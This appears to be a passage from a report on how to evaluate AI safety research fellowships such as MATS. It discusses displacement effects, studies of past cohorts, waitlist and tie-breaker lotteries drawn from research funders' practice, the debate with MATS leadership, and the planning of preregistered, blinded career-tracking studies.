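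Displacement can also inflate the cutoff estimate, because fellows and near-miss applicants compete for the same jobs. Suppose ten fellows and ten near-miss applicants want the same ten jobs, and each group would get five without the fellowship. With the fellowship, fellows get seven and near-miss applicants get three. A cutoff study would report an effect of 40 percentage points, but the fellowship raised fellows' chances by only 20 points and lowered near-miss applicants' chances by 20. The same number of people get jobs either way, but the fellowship is still useful if the fellows do those jobs better than the near-miss applicants they displaced.

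Displacement is probably substantial for junior research jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, and finds that the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them. MATS similarly concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that even organisations with money could not take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few. The interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

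According to the review, senior operations staff and grantmakers are much harder to find. A fellowship that brought an additional capable person into one of those roles would probably displace fewer people. Two programmes with the same effect on their applicants could therefore differ greatly in what they add to the field.

### Employers, mentors and other fellows

A fellowship can help employers without changing what its fellows can do, and a comparison of applicants' careers doesn't measure that benefit. The organisations MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They valued fellowships partly because someone gets to watch a candidate work for months. If a cohort leads to 40 hires and each hire saves the employer 50 hours of senior staff time, the fellowship has saved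 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work.

The same service can make the cutoff estimate overstate a fellowship's value to the field. If an employer prefers someone who narrowly won a fellowship to an equally good near-miss applicant because a mentor can vouch for her, the study counts her job as a gain even though the employer could have hired either. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. A programme designed that way might screen candidates well but do little to improve their skills.

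The comparison also leaves out mentors' time. MATS mentors spend at least an hour a week on each fellow, so a cohort of 120 takes at least 1,200 hours of senior researchers' time, not counting preparation. MATS's co-executive director wrote that mentors are unpaid. Mentoring may leave them less time for their own research or for helping junior colleagues at work, though some gain collaborators or future employees.

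Fellows also affect one another. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% of alumni considered their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. An extra fellow might improve the cohort's discussions or take up a mentor's time that others needed. In the same survey, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less experience of mentoring. A cutoff study cannot measure these effects, because it compares people who were in the cohort with people who were not. Marginal fellows may also benefit from being with the programme's strongest members, so they might gain less in a programme without them.

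### Organisations founded by alumni

According to MATS's call for summer 2026 applicants, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Some teams may exist only because their members met at MATS. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that scholars with earlier AI safety experience generally thought the programme was much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders.

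An evaluator could count founders among narrow winners and near-miss applicants, but founding is rare, so the study would need a large sample. If 10% of marginal fellows and 5% of comparable rejected applicants founded an organisation, a lottery would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and a cutoff study would need more. The count would also leave out the people the new organisations employ, some of whom may be near-miss applicants. If three of 60 near-miss applicants entered the field because a fellow's start-up hired them, the comparison group's rate of entry would rise by 5 points and the fellowship's measured effect on entry would fall by the same amount, because the programme had helped people it rejected.

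These wider effects are easy to exaggerate. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by a leader of MATS, argues that founders multiply the field's capacity by recruiting and training others. It responds to the objection that great founders succeed regardless by arguing that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has produced some great companies and that extra support is unlikely to do harm. That is a reason to support founders, but it does not show how many would have succeeded anyway. A critic of the essay wrote that multiplier effects are hard to achieve and easy to overestimate, because new recruits may drift to easier problems that don't matter. Counting organisations would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether their work is useful.

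### What employers could add

Employers know things that applicants' careers cannot show. When an organisation hires a fellow, an evaluator could ask the employer who else was on the final shortlist and what it would have done if the fellow had not applied. It might have hired the runner-up, searched for another three months or left the post empty. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers re-advertise them would help check these answers. The 2026 auditor found only one organisation that came close to this. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

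Suppose a cutoff study finds that a fellowship raises marginal fellows' chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, and employers say they would have filled 60% of the fellows' jobs equally well without them. The gain to the field is then roughly 15 × 0.4 = 6 points. This assumes that the 60% figure, which covers all fellows hired, also holds for those whose jobs depended on the fellowship. It also assumes that the candidates they displaced found no other jobs in the field. If some did, the gain would be larger.

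Hiring managers' answers are biased too, because managers who have just chosen a candidate have reason to think the runner-up was worse. Asking them to rate the finalists before making an offer would reduce this bias. An evaluator could also check where the runners-up went, since one who soon joined another AI safety organisation still ended up working in the field.

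## How could an AI safety fellowship run a credible study?

The easiest way to study a fellowship is to look up what happened to people the programme has already admitted and rejected. Several programmes could pool these records, though this takes more coordination. A programme could also offer places to people on its waitlist in random order, or hold a lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff. With random selection, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that selectors judged the last applicant admitted and the first rejected to be equally promising, but the process is more demanding for mentors and applicants.

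### Looking back at past cohorts

The evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety programmes in 2026 proposed starting with existing records. Programmes score applicants and keep their contact details, so an evaluator could look up the careers of narrowly admitted and near-miss applicants from past rounds. MATS has run cohorts since winter 2021–22, and most of them were selected at least 18 months ago.

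Looking up the 189 applicants whom MATS mentors ranked for summer 2026 would take only 189 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, if each lookup takes half an hour and two people check each applicant.

At MATS, an evaluator would have to compare applicants within each mentor's list. Mentors may have picked the people with better prospects, so the gap in later careers is a rough upper bound on the effect of an offer. Suppose 60% of applicants who narrowly got an offer and 55% of those who narrowly missed one are in the field later. In a small sample, chance could hide a larger effect, but a 5-point gap across several cohorts would make it hard to claim that an offer raises a marginal applicant's chances by 30 points. A 25-point gap would be harder to interpret, because mentors' good judgement could explain much of it.

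### Pooling records across programmes

No single programme has enough people near its cutoff to detect a modest effect, so the auditor recommended a joint study. Each programme would supply its scores and decisions.

A pooled study could also measure substitution, which happens when applicants rejected by one fellowship join another. MATS cannot see whether someone it rejected joined LASR Labs three months later. With records from both programmes, an analyst could compare people admitted to either with people admitted to neither. Kairos, which runs the part-time research programme SPAR, is already building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer shared standards for measuring outcomes.

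Programmes would have to agree on what counts as an AI safety job. Each could score applicants in its own way, but would need to know what its scores mean. In the discussion of the audit, a hiring manager described a recruitment round that failed because panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, and these differences did not show in the final score.

Pooling could show whether fellowships on average change the careers of marginal applicants, but not which programmes do it best.

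### Calling the waitlist in random order

When someone declines a place, a programme usually offers it to the next person on its waitlist. If staff instead make these offers in random order, chance determines who gets the spare places, and the people who never get an offer become a control group.

MATS had 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist and up to 12 places to give them. If it had offered those places to 12 people on the list at random and all had accepted, an evaluator could have compared them with the other 51. One such round could reliably detect only effects of about 45 percentage points or more. Pooling 12 similar cohorts, which would take four years at MATS's planned pace, would lower that threshold to about 13 points. Each MATS stream has its own short waitlist, so MATS would have to randomize within streams, and a stream with only one person on its waitlist would add nothing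 to the study.

Staff normally stop making offers once the places are full, so the last person offered a place always accepts. As a result, the offer group contains slightly too many people who were keen and free to come. A programme can avoid this bias by fixing the number of offers in advance, even though this might leave the cohort a person or two short. The analyst must also keep people who decline in the offer group.

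This design measures the effect of a late offer on people the programme ranked below its first choices. A place offered at short notice may help a fellow less than one offered with months to prepare.

A programme with several cohorts a year could instead promise everyone on the waitlist a place and randomly choose who starts first. That would be easier on applicants, but the comparison would end when the later group started. At MATS that would be after about four months, which is too soon to learn much about careers.

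### How research funders draw lots

Many research funders already use partial lotteries, in which reviewers assess applications and some of the awards are decided by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to try one, for its Explorer Grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the year as 2013, while the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* gives it as 2015. The council reviews proposals for quality and then chooses among the acceptable ones by ballot. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the scheme's applicants, who favoured the ballot by roughly two to one.

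The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. In a trial with postdoctoral fellowships, panels could draw lots when applications were too close to separate. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that they did so for only 8 of 134 applications. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew. The foundation told applicants beforehand that chance might decide, and the University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* reports that none objected to the principle. The foundation now allows lotteries in all its schemes.

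The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has gone further with its small grants of up to £10,000. Since 2022, its Fellows have only checked whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a lottery has chosen among the roughly 60% that do. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applicants per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

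Most of that rise came from a change in who applied. These researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and if their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, they would have won about 16% of awards. Announcing a lottery may similarly change a fellowship's applicant pool, so a result from a lottery round may not hold for an ordinary one.

The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) draws lots among strong proposals that fall just short of its top rating. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compared four rounds under this system with the four earlier rounds, with about 605 applications in each set. Gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller under the new system, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The ethnicity gap was smaller partly by luck. NERC calculated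 that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points between white applicants and others, but the actual draw left about 9.

Funders mostly adopt lotteries to save panels' time, reduce bias and encourage riskier research, and their evaluations measure those effects. None of the four evaluations compares the later careers of applicants who won and lost the draw, although a draw creates the two groups needed for that comparison. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see research outcomes.

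Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, estimated how large and how long a full trial of funding lotteries would need to be. In their example, a British health research funder would assign fundable proposals either to a lottery or to the usual committee, and the researchers would measure how much the funded projects benefited patients. To detect a moderate difference, the trial would need 264 funded projects, which means 1,320 applications at a 20% success rate. At 180 applications a year, making the awards would take more than seven years, and the outcomes would be known around year 17.

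That trial would test whether lotteries pick better projects than committees do. A fellowship can more easily test whether its places help people, because it can follow everyone in the draw and compare the careers of winners and losers after 18 months.

### Drawing lots only in the middle

If a funder draws lots among everyone who passes a threshold, it can reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises this objection to most current schemes. A fellowship can avoid this problem by admitting its clear first choices, rejecting the clearly weaker applicants and drawing lots only among the rest. The Austrian Science Fund does something similar in its 1000 Ideas programme. Reviewers choose twelve projects, and the fund then draws twelve more by lot from the remaining strong ones, according to Horizons'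 *An almost fair system under stress*.

Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated what a programme gains and loses by widening the band in which chance decides. Let Δ be the share of applicants in the band. At Δ = 0 the design is an ordinary cutoff, and at Δ = 1 it is a lottery among everyone. If scores are spread evenly, half the applicants get a place and outcomes follow a straight line in each group, the design is

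1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a cutoff, meaning that a cutoff study would need that many times more people for the same precision. The formula gives 1.6 when lots decide for the middle third of applicants, and 4 when they decide for everyone.

The loss from using a lottery depends on whether the fellowship helps stronger applicants more. Suppose 100 finalists compete for 50 places, and a place raises the chance of entering the field by 10 points for the weakest finalist, rising steadily to 20 points for the strongest. Admitting the top 50 adds 8.75 people to the field on average, which is 1.25 more than the 7.5 added by a lottery among all 100. If the lottery covers only a middle band containing a share Δ of the finalists, it gives up a share Δ² of that benefit. The loss grows with the square because widening the band gives more places to weaker applicants and also increases the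 score gap between them and the stronger applicants they replace.

| Share of finalists in the draw | People needed, fitting lines to all finalists | People needed, using only those in the draw | People lost to the field, per 100 finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cutoff) | 4.0 | | 0 |
| One fifth | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| One third | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Half | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.31 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

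The middle columns show how many finalists a study would need for the same precision, as a multiple of the number in a full lottery. Fitting straight lines to all the finalists needs fewer people but assumes that outcomes change linearly with score. Using only the finalists in the draw avoids that assumption. The draw helps even when the analyst fits lines, because it produces winners and losers with the same scores throughout the band. Owen and Varian found that a tie-breaker also recovers much of the precision that a cutoff study loses when the analyst fits curves.

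If every finalist would gain equally from the fellowship, choosing among them by lottery would add as many people to the field as choosing the strongest. A lottery would add more people if weaker applicants gain more, as the auditor suspected, and fewer only if the strongest gain most, as the commenter who had worked with ML4Good argued.

Owen and Varian also derived the best width of the band. It depends on r, the extra benefit that stronger applicants get divided by the value the programme puts on information, both in suitable units. The best share of applicants to put in the draw is √(1 − r), and if r is 1 or more the programme should keep its cutoff. Since nobody knows r, they suggest choosing the narrowest band that gives a chosen fraction of the information from a full lottery. Getting half the information requires a draw among the middle 43% of applicants, which gives up 18% of the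 benefit of selecting by score.

Many fellowships admit far fewer than half of their applicants. Owen and Varian considered a programme with places for 15%, which admits the top tenth and allocates the remaining places by lottery among the next tenth. This design estimates how the effect changes with score with about 40% less variance than a cutoff at the 85th percentile. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that when a programme has places for fewer than half its applicants, other designs can do better than admitting a top group, holding a lottery for a middle group and rejecting everyone else. However, some of these designs give even weak applicants a small chance of a place, which few fellowships would accept.

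Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average review scores later received more citations than papers drawn by lottery from the whole group. Review scores were therefore still informative well below the acceptance line, which is a reason for a fellowship to use a lottery only within a narrow band of applicants.

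Wang also describes evidence that small differences near the funding line matter less. In an Australian study of 620 funded grants, 59% would sometimes have lost their funding with a different set of reviewers. When extra federal money let one NIH institute fund 165 grants below its usual line, their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it. This suggests that a random draw near the line would do little damage, though it doesn't prove the two sets were equally good.

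A programme can base the width of its lottery band on how much its reviewers disagree. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) estimate each proposal's rank and its uncertainty, and propose drawing lots among proposals near the funding line whose ranks are too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff.

### The debate with MATS

In the discussion of the 2026 audit, a commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, thought the results would not be worth the cost.

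His main objection was that MATS depends on its mentors, who are unpaid volunteers. He described them, rather than the fellows, as MATS's main client. Top mentors make the final choice and want to work only with the best people, and MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want. He also argued that every cohort matters because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and that slightly worse fellows could do great harm by wasting the best mentors' time. He thought 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and senior hires.

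The auditor replied that urgency is a reason to study past cohorts, because doing so doesn't randomise anyone, impose fellows on mentors or make any cohort worse. The global health commenter agreed that MATS had no reason not to do a retrospective study, but considered it fairly weak evidence and still wanted a trial. The commenter argued that if the differences between fellows at the margin are small, randomising one round would do little harm and could show which parts of the programme help. MATS might learn, for instance, that it gets people more jobs but not better ones.

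Kidd's objections are strong against randomising a whole cohort. They are much weaker against studying past cohorts, because enough time has already passed to see results for most of them. If a programme draws lots for the last place on each mentor's list, the strength of the objections depends on how it runs the draw.

A mentor with four places could name three people she definitely wants and two she would be equally happy to have as the fourth. MATS would then toss a coin to choose between those two. A mentor who clearly preferred her fourth choice to her fifth would not name a pair, so no mentor would have to accept a fellow she considered worse. If 30 streams did this, coin tosses would decide 30 of about 120 places. One round could detect only effects of about 36 percentage points or more, and a year of three rounds could detect effects of about 21 or more. The result would apply only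 to applicants whom mentors could not choose between.

Kidd suggested quicker measures, such as having experts assess the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme. This could help MATS compare mentors or choose fellows better. Like mentors' ratings, these assessments cannot measure the programme's effect, because near-miss applicants produce no research at MATS. An evaluator could ask them to submit whatever research they did in the same months, but those who had done little would be least likely to reply.

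Others in the discussion worried about fairness. One called randomisation "ethically a bit savage" at a critical point in someone's career. Another replied that a lottery is fair if the ranking is mostly noise and the programme explains the rules beforehand. They suggested giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate stating that they had reached the selected group.

A certificate would also change what the study measures. If everyone in the draw could prove that the programme judged them good enough, any gap between winners and losers would come mainly from the training, money and contacts rather than the credential. The Swiss foundation already has a category for proposals that are "approved but not funded". In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive said that people who lost its draw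 could tell their universities they had passed the quality test.

### What to decide before looking at anyone's career

Stafford and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a trial first define five things, taken from guidance for medical trials. For a fellowship, they might be defined as follows.

| What to define | Example |
|---|---|
| Whom the study covers | Everyone whom a mentor ranked in the named rounds |
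| What it compares | An offer in that round with no offer in that round |
| Outcome | Paid AI safety work, at least half-time, 18 months after the decision, in a post the programme does not fund |
| How to express the difference | Percentage points, with an interval |
| What to do about other events | Keep people in their original group if they decline, get in later or join another programme |

The study needs one main outcome, because an analyst with ten to choose from can usually find one that looks good. Secondary outcomes could be papers per original applicant and the time until a person's first such post, which is closer to MATS's aim of speeding people up.

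The study needs a written definition of "AI safety work" that settles in advance whether to count, for example, a security engineer at a frontier AI company or a doctoral student whose thesis touches on safety. The evaluator can test the definition on 20 alumni from a cohort outside the study, revise it to resolve any disagreements, and then leave it unchanged.

### Which records to keep

Most of these records cost nothing to keep at the time and are hard to reconstruct later:

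- each reviewer's own score before any discussion, with a code for the reviewer and the criteria in force;
- each mentor's ranked list as she first submitted it, the number of places she had, and the applicants' own preferences;
- every later change with its date and reason, including declined offers, calls to the waitlist and admissions by another route;
- who took part in any draw, the odds each person had and how staff carried it out;
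- what the programme told and offered the people it turned away;
- a code for each person that stays the same from one round to the next.

A fellowship should record any help it gives rejected applicants, because that help can shrink the measured effect of admission. The treatment of rejected applicants varies widely. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that puts near-miss applicants on a waitlist. The Horizon Career Accelerator, which helps people into policy work, invites its strongest rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington at its own expense and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

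If reviewers working independently often give the same application very different scores, asking each reviewer to write down separately what they were looking for may reveal why.

### Tracing and coding careers

The evaluator should search the same public sources for every applicant, such as staff pages, papers and LinkedIn, and spend the same time on each. A programme knows much more about its alumni than about the applicants it rejected, and using that knowledge would make fellows look more successful. The evaluator should record "not found" as a separate category and report it for each group. She can then recalculate the result as if everyone she could not find were in the field, and again as if none were.

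The people who decide whether a job counts as AI safety work should not know who was admitted. A fellow's LinkedIn page usually lists the fellowship, so one person can collect the records and delete every mention of a training programme before two coders classify each record separately. Blinding will sometimes fail, for instance when a coder recognises a name. The coders should therefore guess at the end who had been a fellow, and the study should report how often they were right.

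### Registration, consent and independence

The global health commenter pointed out that a programme could easily cheat by running the comparison privately, then giving its data to an outside evaluator if the result looked good and otherwise saying nothing. The auditor recommended publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan, with a date stamp, before anyone sees the data.

A study of past cohorts can only be partly preregistered, because staff already know roughly how their alumni have done. They usually know much less about the people they rejected, so a programme should register its plan before anyone looks up near-miss applicants. The plan should name the rounds to be included and commit the programme to publishing the results, whatever they are. The programme should also give an outsider the full list of applicants for those rounds, so that they can check the number of names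 against the application and offer figures that programmes such as MATS publish.

A programme should address data protection before any records leave it. People gave their information in order to apply, and a study of their careers is a different purpose. As the auditor noted, the programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment that its legitimate interest in the research outweighs the intrusion. Relying on fresh consent can bias the study, because rejected applicants will probably agree less often than alumni, and those who left the field least of all. For future rounds, it would be better to put a consent box on the application form. Applicants would then choose before they know the result, so the result could not affect who agrees. Ticking the box should not influence selection.

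The analyst should work with codes instead of names, and someone else should keep the key. Even then, results from small cohorts can identify people. For example, a table showing that one of two near-miss applicants in a named stream left the field would identify someone. NERC rounded its published counts for this reason.

Kidd at first doubted that outside analysts would do better than Coefficient Giving's own investigations, because judging AI safety work takes detailed knowledge of the field. He later wrote that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be preferable, and that he would support an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, if funding one did not give him a conflict of interest. Specialists could define AI safety work and decide borderline cases without knowing who had been a fellow. The comparison needs a statistician whose pay does not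 depend on the result, and a funder that supports several programmes could hire one for all of them.
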